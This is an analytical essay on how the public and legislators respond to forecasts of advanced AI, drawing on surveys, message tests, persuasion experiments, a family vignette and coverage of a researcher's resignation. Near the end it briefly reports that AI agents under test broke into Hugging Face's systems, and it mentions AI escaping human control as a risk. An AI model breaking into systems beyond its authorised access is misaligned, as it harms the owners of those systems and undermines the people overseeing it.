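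The definition of intelligence matters more than it seems to, both for comparing forecasts and for writing laws, because a law has to specify what it forbids. Guilmain told the committee that he couldn't define superintelligence, and he doubted that Canada should impose a moratorium on something it couldn't define. The definition didn't matter at Maria's table, because she talked about office work, which people can recognise without a theory of the mind.

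Questions about jobs are clearly important, since Ana has to choose a course and governments have to decide about retraining. But when Altman answered about jobs, he didn't explain to the senators what he had meant by a threat to humanity. An important follow-up question can still leave the first one unanswered, which may be why Marcus was dissatisfied.

The father's question about water is a better one than Maria might think. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, cites research on the use of drinking water to cool servers, and on companies that build data centres in parts of Latin America with a high risk of drought. For a town considering a planning application, the amount of water could decide the matter. It has less bearing on Maria's three-year forecast, which it would affect only if shortages or local opposition held up enough construction to slow the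 development of AI. That is conceivable, given how fast the industry has been building. Leach also cites figures for North America, where the data-centre capacity under construction roughly doubled during 2023, from 2,688 to 5,341 megawatts. If Maria's father asked whether the industry could find enough water and electricity to keep growing at that rate, he would be asking about her forecast.

"What should I do differently?" is almost always a good question, but believing the forecast doesn't answer it. A person who expects AGI within ten years might take the family trip to Italy now, reasoning that by 2040 everyone will be either much richer or dead. Another person with the same forecast might cancel the trip and invest the money, because shares could rise enormously in the meantime. They disagree about what money will be worth after AGI arrives, so they should ask about that next.

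Choices also differ in how much harm they do if the forecast is wrong. Copying irreplaceable photographs to an offline drive takes an hour and protects them from ordinary computer failures as well as AI-assisted attacks. Spending more time with elderly grandparents is worthwhile whether or not the forecast is right. Putting off having children until one's forties, in the hope that AI will have transformed fertility medicine by then, is much riskier, because people who do so may be unable to have children if it hasn't.

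### Which questions are the diversion?

So far Maria's subject has been the main one and her father's the side issue, but some critics of the AI industry see it the other way round. They think that the central questions are who owns these systems, who profits, who is harmed and who is held responsible, and that talk of superintelligence distracts from them.

Leach makes a version of this argument after studying six Senate hearings, including the one with Altman. In Leach's account, when people describe AI as something that thinks and acts for itself, they stop seeing it as a product that particular companies chose to build. AGI then seems like a necessary goal, and using people's data, energy and water to reach it seems unfortunate but unavoidable. Legislators who accept this picture will tend to ask the companies for help, since the companies seem to understand the technology best. The overwhelming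 majority of witnesses at the six hearings represented the technology industry.

Leach borrows an example from the political theorist Langdon Winner. University researchers in California developed a machine that harvested tomatoes cheaply, but only large farms could afford it, and an estimated 32,000 jobs disappeared. An organisation representing farm workers sued over the use of public money. Many people thought of machines as neutral tools, so they dismissed the objectors as enemies of progress. The workers wanted to know why the public had paid for something that benefited a few private interests. That was a harder question than whether the harvester worked, but people treated it as a side issue.

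This is a good reason to be careful about calling anyone's question a diversion, but it doesn't show that superintelligence is a diversion. The tomato harvester did roughly what its makers said it would, and its owners could switch it off. Bourgon claims that this may not be true of future AI. If he is right, knowing who owns the machine won't be enough. Some people doubt his claim altogether, and if they are right, ownership may be most of what matters.

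The Senate exchange also fits poorly with the idea that companies talk about superintelligence to avoid questions about power. Blumenthal had just quoted Altman's own words to him about the end of humanity, which gave Altman an ideal opportunity to distract the senators with science fiction if he had wanted to. He talked about better jobs and a useful tool instead. He doesn't always avoid the subject, since he signed the statement on the risk of extinction later that month. A critic could reply that both messages suit OpenAI, because one makes its product sound safe and the other makes it sound powerful. That may be true, but if every possible answer counts as a diversion, we learn little about any answer by calling it one.

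The two sets of questions also overlap more than one would think from the quarrel. Bourgon asked the House of Commons to make the heads of AI companies testify under oath about the dangers, and he wanted governments to restrict the chips and data centres that the race depends on. Both demands concern power and accountability. By the relevance test, "Who controls the systems?" matters whether AI turns out to be a tool or something more, and "Could anyone lose control of them?" matters because the answer affects whether regulating the owners would be enough.

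Questions about extinction and surveillance do compete for time. In an hour with two witnesses, a member who asks about one has less time to ask about the other. When a member wondered why AI was so different from earlier inventions, Bourgon said that "we're allowed to have many problems at once". A parliament can hold more than one hearing, as the Senate subcommittee did, though its attention is limited. Researchers have tested in an experiment whether warnings of extinction distract the public from present harms, but public attention is not the same as time in a committee hearing.

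### What a proper count would need

A brief search found no systematic study of the questions people ask after hearing that advanced AI may be near. Leach's study of 15 hours of testimony from 21 people comes closest, but it analyses the stories participants told about AI and doesn't sort the senators' questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience's beliefs before and after a Harvard talk on the danger of superintelligence in March 2026, but the answers don't show what the audience wanted to know.

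A larger count could use *C-QUERI* (2025), which introduces a collection of questions and answers from US congressional hearings for studying who asks what and how witnesses respond. A researcher could take the hearings in which a witness predicted very capable AI and have two people sort the questions independently. The researcher would also need a comparison, such as hearings on pandemics or nuclear power. If questions move to side issues just as often there, the cause is probably the way hearings work rather than the subject of AI.

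An experiment could separate some of the causes. Everyone would hear the same forecast, but a random half would first read Byrnes's description of an AI that founds companies. A random half of each group would also get a short list of things they could do. Everyone would then write down the first question they wanted to ask. If the description changed the questions, people had been picturing a different kind of AI. If the list changed them, people had been looking for something to act on. The experiment would reveal little about politeness, because people have little reason to be tactful in a questionnaire, and the family conversations where tact matters more are rarely recorded.

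## Which messages do people respond to in tests?

Maria might do better at the next family dinner if she talked instead about what work Elena's son will find, children who confide in chatbots, or the possible end of humanity. Researchers have tested messages like these on thousands of people but measured different outcomes, which are easy to confuse.

| Outcome | What it might look like in Maria's family | How a researcher could measure it |
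|---|---|---|
| Attention | Her father stops eating and listens | Count internet searches or clicks |
| Belief | Tom raises his estimate from 5 to 10 percent | Ask how likely something is |
| Salience | Elena puts AI above rents when she decides how to vote | Ask people to rank AI among other problems |
| Action | Ana writes to a politician or finds a course she can leave early | Count signatures, donations or enrolments |

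A message can have one of these effects without the others. Ana has believed Maria since the first dinner, and someone who signs a petition to please a friend may not believe its claims.

Warnings of extinction can attract attention, at least briefly. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" jumped in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction risk. An international summit on AI safety that November had little effect on these searches. But searches depend on news coverage, so they can't show which message would work best if people heard each one equally often.

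### Ranking 18 messages

Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

The test used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. Respondents saw each message about three times on average.

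A smaller version shows how this works. Suppose Ana answers three questions about six messages, one on each theme:

- From jobs, children, weapons and extinction, she picks jobs as the most compelling and extinction as the least.
- From jobs, weapons, mental health and inequality, she picks jobs as the most compelling and inequality as the least.
- From children, mental health, inequality and extinction, she picks children as the most compelling and extinction as the least.

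The simplest way to score a message is to subtract the number of times she picked it as the least compelling from the number of times she picked it as the most compelling, then divide by two, the number of times she saw each message. The last two columns of the table give invented chances that Ana and Tom would sign a petition after reading each message.

| Message | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score | Ana's chance of signing | Tom's chance of signing |
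|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 2 | 0 | +1 | 60% | 6% |
| Children | 1 | 0 | +0.5 | 55% | 5% |
| Weapons | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 4% |
| Mental health | 0 | 0 | 0 | 45% | 3% |
| Inequality | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 40% | 2% |
| Extinction | 0 | 2 | −1 | 35% | 1% |

Tom would hardly ever sign anything, but he ranks the messages in the same order as Ana, so he would make the same choices and produce the same scores. Ana is almost six times as likely to sign in response to the message that works worst on her as Tom is in response to the one that works best on him. The scores add up to zero, so some messages must score below zero even if all of them work.

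MaxDiff is useful for deciding which message to use because it makes respondents choose between messages. When people rate messages one at a time, they often give nearly all of them high marks.

In the real survey, jobs scored highest on average. All three messages about children did well, and weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Respondents more often rejected the messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, although it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

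The mental health theme scored poorly largely because of one message: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average score was zero. When a theme has only three messages, one unpopular message can lower its average considerably. A different message about extinction might also have scored better, though Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme mattered more than how they presented it.

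### What the ranking leaves out

People surveyed by Trippenbach and colleagues found the survey's messages about existential risk less compelling than its messages about other themes. Like Ana and Tom's scores, these results don't measure how well any message works on its own. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public", which is a broader claim than their survey supports.

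The results also don't show what respondents believed. Someone who thinks AI could never kill everyone would put extinction last, but so might someone who is terrified of it and sees nothing they can do about it. The results therefore can't confirm Trippenbach and colleagues' explanations, such as fear of death and exponential growth bias.

Concern about extinction looks much more common when people don't have to choose between it and other risks. In the group's own survey of about 10,000 people in five countries in June 2025, 57 percent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite polls in which about 60 percent were concerned about losing control of AI. The countries and wording differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But people may worry about both and still find messages about jobs more compelling.

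Nobody in the message test had to sign or send anything. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, far fewer people signed a petition than said they would.

An average score can also obscure a message's effect on the people a campaign most needs. Suppose 95 people in 100 find the extinction message the least compelling, but the other five find it so convincing that they join a campaign. The message would score badly, but it might recruit more activists than a message about jobs that everyone mildly likes. Trippenbach and colleagues say warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, and they consider themselves unusual in this respect.

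The four people who wrote the paper have a stake in the result. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public, and the paper presents the survey as validation of a strategy they were already recommending. But they are worried about catastrophe, so it would probably have suited them if the public had found that theme the most compelling. Instead it came last, so the finding isn't obviously self-serving.

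The survey's six themes were all kinds of harm, and none was the arrival of transformative AI within a few years. So Maria can't learn from it whether adding "within three years" makes a message about jobs more or less compelling.

### Do warnings of extinction push out other worries?

A message that ranks last can still change what people believe. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this with three preregistered online experiments. They also tested whether warnings of extinction make people care less about harms that AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation.

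The researchers recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, to keep the writing style consistent across topics.

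The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and three or four would be expected to look significant by chance even if none were true.

| What people rated | Scale | February | May | June |
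|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential catastrophe | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| How likely immediate harms are within ten years | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How serious immediate harms would be | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Reading the headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, equivalent to one reader in four moving up a point. On a ten-point scale in June, the increase was 0.31 points and no longer statistically significant after the correction. Because the control group read nothing, part of the effect could come from reading anything about AI. Each person took part only once, so we don't know how long the change lasted.

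The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. The only sign that they distracted people from those harms was a fall in concern of 0.42 in May, which only just missed significance after the correction. In the larger June experiment, concern rose slightly, with a margin of error from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as May's is unlikely there. The gap between the two results is also bigger than chance would usually produce. Two differences between the experiments may have contributed: half of the May participants were British, and each May participant rated only one immediate harm, while June participants rated all of them.

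Critics who say extinction is a distraction could still object that a respondent can rate both dangers at 8 out of 10 without having to rank one above the other. These ratings measure belief, and the critics are at least as concerned with what people pay attention to and act on. Hoes and Gilardi list 19 outcomes, including rankings and a petition, but in their article they judge whether extinction is a distraction by the ratings of capability, likelihood and seriousness.

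*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, makes a similar distinction. It counts the experiments as evidence against a simple version of the distraction theory, in which talk of extinction makes individuals stop worrying about present harms. The experiments do not settle whether such talk affects funding, the choice of experts or what regulators work on.

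### A ban that most people want, or hardly anyone

When a message proposes a policy, people's support also depends on which alternatives they are offered. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,007 likely US voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. The institute, an advocacy body, designed and ran the survey itself.

When asked to choose between a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's and no regulation at all, voters chose the ban by 63 percent to 17. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, only 21 percent chose the ban and 66 percent chose the standards. Campaigners and opponents could therefore truthfully report very different levels of support for a ban, depending on which comparison they cite.

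The institute found the same thing with data centres. When the alternative was to allow them with no AI-specific rules, 57 percent preferred a local ban. When the alternative was to allow them with safety rules and protections for workers, 38 percent preferred the ban, although its wording was identical.

Across eight questions about federal oversight, support ranged from 59 percent for national-security testing to 78 percent for mandatory standards over no regulation. The questions described different policies, so wording alone doesn't explain the range. But a majority favored oversight on all eight, so the result probably doesn't depend on one clever phrase.

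The AI Policy Institute says it paired each option with its strongest objection, and it has published the full questionnaire. In 2023 it also had the polling company YouGov repeat some of its earlier questions, with similar results. This suggests that the people the institute surveys aren't unusual, but YouGov used the same wording, so the repeat didn't test whether the wording was fair.

The highest figures come from statements that voters could simply agree with. For example, 86 percent agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. The question included nothing about how the switch would work or what it would cost, and agreeing didn't commit voters to anything.

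Even when support is this broad, AI can be a low priority for voters. Someone can want an off switch and still choose a candidate for their policy on rents. Society Speaks' *Do Americans really hate AI?* (2026), a repost of a blog entry, cites a survey by the pollster David Shor in which AI was only the 29th most important issue to Americans. In the institute's survey, 74 percent expected AI to become a more important political issue than it is now, but that is a forecast, not a measure of how much they care about it today.

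### Getting someone to sign

The best recent evidence on whether messages get people to act comes from petitions that weren't about AI. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) gave each of 14,779 British adults one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Some then chatted for about seven minutes with an AI model that tried to get them to sign, while a control group chatted with one about a neutral topic. The study counted people as signing only if they went to a separate website, gave their name and email address, and agreed to receive emails.

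The persuasive chats raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. People also gave slightly more money to the organisation behind the petition, about £0.08 more each in the first experiment. So a brief exchange can lead people to take small actions, at least when researchers pay them to take part.

The chats that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues told some models to focus on information about the issue. In the second experiment, this was among the best ways to increase support for a petition's cause, but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures (+16.2 points). Helping people plan when and how they would act increased signatures more (+21.2), and a mixture of all the strategies increased them most (+23.7).

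Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between a strategy's effect on opinions and its effect on signatures, but they could easily have missed a moderate one. They compared only 15 versions of the chat in the first experiment and eight in the second, so a correlation would have had to exceed about 0.5 in the first and 0.7 in the second to be statistically significant.

Maria may find it more useful that the chats changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the cause, and increased signatures mainly among people who did. If the same is true of messages about AI, more facts might change Tom's mind but do little for Ana, who already agrees and may need help deciding what to do next.

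There may be a similar split in how people respond to messages about AI risk. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* summarises an Oxford master's dissertation on 1,200 Americans that has not been peer reviewed. Fear and a credible message seemed to matter most for how dangerous people thought AI was. Conveying that regulation would work seemed to matter even more than either of these for whether people supported it. People who felt strong emotions, whether hope or fear, were more likely to want to read or talk about the risks.

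None of these experiments measured what people did after hearing a short timeline. Battiston and colleagues came closest. They tested politicians' statements about AI and jobs, which didn't make people more willing overall to sign a petition. A politician's statement is a weaker test than a chat, though, because people can't get their objections answered or get help planning.

### Does leading with jobs close the gap?

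Trippenbach and colleagues recommend talking about jobs and children because they hope these worries will make AI a more prominent issue, not because they consider them the worst dangers. They hope politicians will respond with rules that also reduce the risk of catastrophe, such as independent audits and safety tests before release. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into environmental policy. They also admit that politicians might stop at something superficial, such as age limits for chatbots.

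One detailed example starts with suicides involving chatbots, where testing a product before release is an obvious remedy. Testing is a less obvious remedy for unemployment, because an AI system could pass every safety test and still replace a worker.

A campaign that makes people anxious about work can't be sure that they will direct their anxiety at AI companies. In *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026) analysed a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians from November 2023. The largest group, 37.5 percent, expected AI to replace workers' skills and benefit only companies. Compared with people who expected AI to make workers better at their jobs, this group was more likely to favour taxing and regulating AI, but also more likely to favour reducing immigration. The survey doesn't show that worry about AI caused either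 preference.

In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. This is a problem for a paper about mobilising the public, because the theme that ranked highest may lead people to retrain rather than protest.

*Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (2026), by Armin Granulo, Andreas Raff and Christoph Fuchs, reports a similar result from an experiment with 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States. Some read a scenario in which AI replaces human workers, and others read one in which it creates new jobs. Those who read about replacement trusted democracy less and were less willing to engage politically with the future of AI.

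Granulo, Raff and Fuchs compared the two scenarios only with each other, so the gloomy one may have discouraged people or the hopeful one may have encouraged them. They also measured willingness rather than action. Their result seems to conflict with the three-country experiment, in which a pessimistic statement about jobs made more people want politicians to intervene. But both could be true, since people can want politicians to solve a problem without wanting to get involved themselves. According to the University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*, the researchers did not study the psychological mechanism. They suggest telling people that AI's effect on work isn't fixed and that democratic decisions can shape it. This resembles Witte's advice to combine a threat with something people can do about it.

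A message about jobs changes the subject only if the speaker wanted to talk about something else. Maria's claim was about office work, so jobs are her subject. She would still have to persuade people of the date, since they can worry about AI taking jobs and think it will happen in 2060. Menon and Zhang's experiment suggests that naming a near date won't be enough. If Ana responds by finding a more flexible course, Maria has brought Ana's plans into line with her belief, even if Ana never writes to a politician.

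A speaker who mainly fears extinction but starts by talking about jobs creates the same problem as Altman's answer to Senator Blumenthal. Listeners come away thinking about employment and may reasonably assume that it is the speaker's main concern. Starting with jobs might still help if people who first worry about their jobs later become more willing to consider the risk of extinction. To test this, a researcher would have to give one group the message about jobs and then the warning about extinction a few weeks later, give another group only the warning, and compare what the two groups then believe and do.

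## Do stories, demonstrations, conversations or events close the gap?

Choosing a better theme won't help Maria if Tom can't picture what she means, or if he last tried a chatbot two years ago and found it hopeless. She could give him a story about the next few years, let him use the latest AI, write him a careful letter, or wait for events in the news to change his mind. Each addresses a different obstacle, and the evidence for them is uneven.

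### Stories about the next few years

*AI 2027*, the scenario Scott Alexander helped write, describes month by month how superintelligence might arrive. It could help people who accept the argument in general but can't imagine the steps, as Joe Carlsmith once couldn't. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is mainly for people who can imagine a very capable AI but don't see why it would be dangerous.

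In *A personal letter on transformative AI*, George Rosenfeld, who works on AI at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, recommends both the scenario and the book to his friends and family, with reservations about each. The scenario's date is earlier than he expects and earlier than its writers' median guess. He considers the book overconfident because he doesn't think a superintelligence would definitely kill everyone.

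Detail makes a story easier to picture, but it also makes the story less likely to come true exactly as told. Suppose a scenario has six steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening if the previous ones did. The whole sequence then has only a 26 percent chance:

0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26

The scenario can mislead readers in two ways. Ana might think it is more likely than a vague forecast that AI will transform the world, because it is vivid, even though the vague forecast would also be right if events unfolded differently. Tom might find one month of the scenario implausible and reject the broader claim because of it.

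Sales and page views would show how many people opened these works, but not whether the works changed anyone's mind. Someone who buys a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was probably already interested in the subject. National polls can't show much either. If one adult in 200 read the book and it convinced every reader, the share of worried people would rise by at most half a percentage point, which is too little for an ordinary poll to detect.

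Polls suggest that neither work alarmed the general public. In March 2026, after both had come out, YouGov found 41 percent of Americans at least somewhat concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned that AI would do so, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Because the two questions differ, the comparison could miss a modest change, but it would probably show a large increase in concern.

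A story about advanced AI may have more effect by influencing a few powerful readers than by changing the average reader's mind. To measure its effect on ordinary readers, a researcher could give it to a random half of a group, give the other half an equally long story about something else, and ask everyone a month later when they expect AI to do office work.

### Letting people try it

A demonstration is supposed to correct an outdated idea of what AI can do. The blogger who compared people to the inhabitants of Clock Town reported that most listeners were nodding within five minutes of seeing the latest tools. Haslberger and colleagues tested something similar in an experiment and got results they had not expected.

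For *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia recruited 1,041 working-age adults in the United Kingdom who had ChatGPT accounts. In July 2023 the participants did three tasks that resemble office work: improving an email about a dispute between colleagues, judging which of two opposing texts was more persuasive, and answering questions about a complicated document. The researchers encouraged 504 of them, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. The best tenth of each group earned a bonus.

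Contrary to the researchers' preregistered predictions, using ChatGPT did not make people more afraid of losing their jobs or more negative about AI. On average, the ChatGPT group was no more likely to expect to lose work within five years to a machine or to a person with better technical skills. Its members were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial to themselves and in general, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or want the government to limit it.

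The ChatGPT group nevertheless wanted the government to do more for workers, especially by providing training. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that participants expected to benefit but worried about others who wouldn't. This is plausible, but the researchers had not preregistered the explanation. They also caution that participants may have placed themselves further to the left partly because they had just answered questions about social policy.

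The average doesn't reflect some differences between groups. The table shows the share who thought they were likely to lose their job because other people had better technical skills.

| Group | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 8% | 10% |
| Women | 13% | 7% |
| With a degree | 11% | 8% |
| Without a degree | 6% | 14% |

The rise among people without a degree was statistically significant. They may have realised that a colleague who uses these tools well could do their work too. But Haslberger and colleagues compared several kinds of groups, so one significant result could be due to chance. Because so few people in either group were worried, the experiment could also have missed a rise of up to about 4 points in the overall average.

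This is good evidence that half an hour with a useful tool can make people like it more. It is weaker evidence that a demonstration would persuade Tom. Haslberger and colleagues didn't ask when AI would be able to do all office work, and someone can become surer that it will without feeling worse about their own job. Their participants had also chosen to open a ChatGPT account, though 23 percent said they never used it. And a chatbot tidying up an email in 2023 is a poor substitute for a demonstration of the AI agents of late 2026, which can carry out software projects that would take a person many hours.

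More recent surveys show that frequent use and worry can go together. In the six-wave survey by Hartley and colleagues, American workers who used AI more rated their own risk of losing their jobs higher. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports growing concern among young adults. A Russian news report, *Больше половины молодых американцев теперь боятся ИИ* (2026), compares Pew's results with a Gallup poll in which 51 percent of people aged 14 to 29 used generative AI at least weekly, and concludes that frequent use doesn't reduce anxiety. The comparison can't establish that, because the two polls questioned different people and the frequent users may not have been the worried ones. The users might also have worried even more if they hadn't used AI.

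The surveys and the experiment could all be right. People may be pleased when they first succeed with ChatGPT, but unsettled after months of watching it take over parts of their work. Newer AI may also be more unsettling than ChatGPT was in 2023. Repeating the experiment with a current agent and following the participants for several months would help distinguish between these explanations.

A demonstration of today's AI also can't show how fast the technology is improving. To show that, Maria would have to let Tom try the same task on an old model and a new one. The trend persuaded Rosenfeld that AI could soon transform the world, even though, in the spring of 2026, he didn't find it very useful in his own work.

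### A letter to friends and family

Rosenfeld sent his letter at the start of April 2026 to people who were new to these arguments. Maria can say only one sentence at a dinner before somebody laughs, but a letter lets its writer answer several objections before readers raise them. The order in which Rosenfeld answers them is instructive.

| Part of the letter | What Rosenfeld writes | Reaction it might prevent |
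|---|---|---|
| Opening | The idea sounds like science fiction, few people share it, and he doubted it for a long time | "He has no idea how strange this sounds" |
| Why AI matters | It might do everything people can, so workers might have no other jobs to move to, and science could speed up enormously | "It's only a chatbot" |
| The trend | AI has not transformed the world yet, but the tasks it can do keep getting longer | "It can't even do my job" |
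| The risks | Misuse, extreme concentration of power and, last, AI escaping human control | "This is *The Terminator*" |
| The benefits | Cures for diseases, less poverty and greater abundance | "He just hates technology" |
| What to do | Learn more, form a view, talk to people, contact a politician or work on the problem | "There's nothing I can do" |

He makes the claim about capability before the claim about danger, so a reader can accept the first even if they reject the second. He also leaves the least intuitive danger, which he calls "the most sci-fi risk of all", until last, so someone who stops reading there has already read about the others.

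Rosenfeld says the trend could level off, the remaining obstacles could prove harder than they look, and the world could coordinate to slow down. He calls a reader's scepticism "very reasonable". He thinks people will more likely than not avoid the worst catastrophes, but he finds the risk frighteningly high.

But he mostly expresses his uncertainty in words such as "plausible", which one reader may take to mean 5 percent and another 50. He also gives no date of his own for transformative AI, so a friend who wants to check in 2028 whether he was right will have trouble deciding what he predicted. The most specific forecast in the letter comes from Ajeya Cotra, a former colleague with a strong forecasting record. In January she expected AI to manage 24-hour software tasks by the end of 2026, and within a few months she raised that to more than 100 hours. Rosenfeld says she thinks AI might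 surpass the best human experts at any computer-based task by the early 2030s.

Rosenfeld also relies partly on warnings from the heads of AI companies, which are weak evidence because the speakers have a stake. He cites Anthropic's revenue growth too, from $100 million a year at the end of 2023 to $9 billion at the end of 2025, which is harder to dismiss as talk. He admits that technologies can grow explosively at first without changing civilisation, and that the investment behind AI could be a bubble.

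The letter is less useful to Ana than to Tom. Rosenfeld's suggestions come at the end and are mostly about influencing AI. For her career, the letter offers a link to an article on how not to lose your job to AI. ControlAI's adviser found it better to mention possible actions much earlier when she briefed British parliamentarians, though the parliamentarians were already looking for something they could do in their jobs.

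Rosenfeld doesn't report how his friends and family responded to his letter. He says writing it made him feel less alone with his views, but that isn't evidence that it persuaded anyone. The closest comparison is the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which information was good at changing opinions but help with planning got more signatures.

Ana would therefore probably gain more from an evening comparing courses with Maria's help. The petitions were not about AI, though, and people signed them after chatting with an AI model that could answer their objections, while a letter writer can only guess at them. Rosenfeld does have an advantage over a stranger because his readers know him and can call him.

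### Why one resignation drew so much attention

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". He had joined Anthropic earlier that year partly because of its reputation for safety, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. He denied that his warning was a marketing stunt and said executives who sounded calm in the press expressed fear in private.

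Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's post about resigning from OpenAI, according to *I Agree With Jacob* by the blogger paddo (2026). These figures come from one blog and count how often a post appeared on a screen, not how many people read it. Coxon's warning was not necessarily 28 times as persuasive, because people who see a shared post can share it again, which can turn a small difference in early interest into a very large one.

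Coxon's claims about extinction weren't new. Prospect points out that Nick Bostrom had published *Superintelligence* in 2014, that Stephen Hawking had warned repeatedly, and that Yudkowsky and Soares had published their book a year before Coxon resigned. He also wasn't the first insider to leave. Hinton and Kokotajlo, who were better known, had left years earlier. So neither his message nor his resignation is enough to explain the response.

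His colleagues' reaction was more unusual. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Hubinger put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Their agreement made it harder to dismiss Coxon's accusation of recklessness as the complaint of a disgruntled employee. It also acted partly as a fire alarm by showing other worried people that they weren't alone.

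The timing helped as well. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*, a Polish news report, lists several other things that happened within days:

- Coxon gave an interview to the *Wall Street Journal*.
- Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that he feared nobody was prepared for the consequences of rapid progress, and called for a coordinated slowdown.
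- On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI said that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics.

Well-known people then passed the warning on. TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka şirketi Anthropic araştırmacısı Coxon'un istifası yankı uyandırdı* (2026) names the investor Bill Ackman, who called it worrying, as well as Andrew Yang, Alex Berenson and Krystal Ball. Their followers differ politically, so the post could reach people who would never have followed an AI researcher.

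Any of these could have made the difference, and several probably did. In June, before the attack on Hugging Face, a pollster told The Argument he or she worried that voters wouldn't care more about AI without a crisis. The events of the summer fit that prediction, but they also fit Prospect's suggestion that Coxon's posts were the final straw after a long period of growing unease.

### Did the press trust insiders too readily?

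Prospect complains that journalists hardly questioned where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from. The linguist Emily Bender objects to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". In her view, the press listens to people from the industry whether they promise wonders or predict disaster, and ignores the industry's critics or treats them as token opposition. She wants more kinds of expertise in the discussion. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, argues that rules built around an imagined future would distract governments from the power AI companies already have.

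Journalists had more reason to trust Coxon about what AI developers believed than about the danger itself. He said that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He was in a good position to know what his colleagues said, and Hubinger's reply supported him, although two employees can't speak for two companies. Coxon also said the danger was real. Three years of pretraining research may help someone judge how fast models are improving, but nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction, and Hubinger's 10 percent is a personal estimate.

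A journalist could have reported the first claim as news and asked economists, engineers and sceptics about the second. Bender's criticism is strongest where reporters treated an insider's sincerity as evidence that he was right, though their mistake doesn't show that he was wrong. Prospect's description of an industry that cultivated a myth of its own genius also fits Coxon poorly, because he was attacking his employers, though a critic could say that he still exaggerated the power of what they make.

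### What the polls show before and after

Did all this change what the public thinks? Our World in Data's *Data update* notes that surveys rarely repeat the same question about AI over a long period. The next table contains only questions that pollsters asked at least twice.

| Question | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44%, April 2025 | 55%, March 2026 |
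| AI will reduce job opportunities (Quinnipiac) | 56%, April 2025 | 70%, March 2026 |
| The government isn't doing enough to regulate AI (Quinnipiac) | 69%, April 2025 | 74%, March 2026 |
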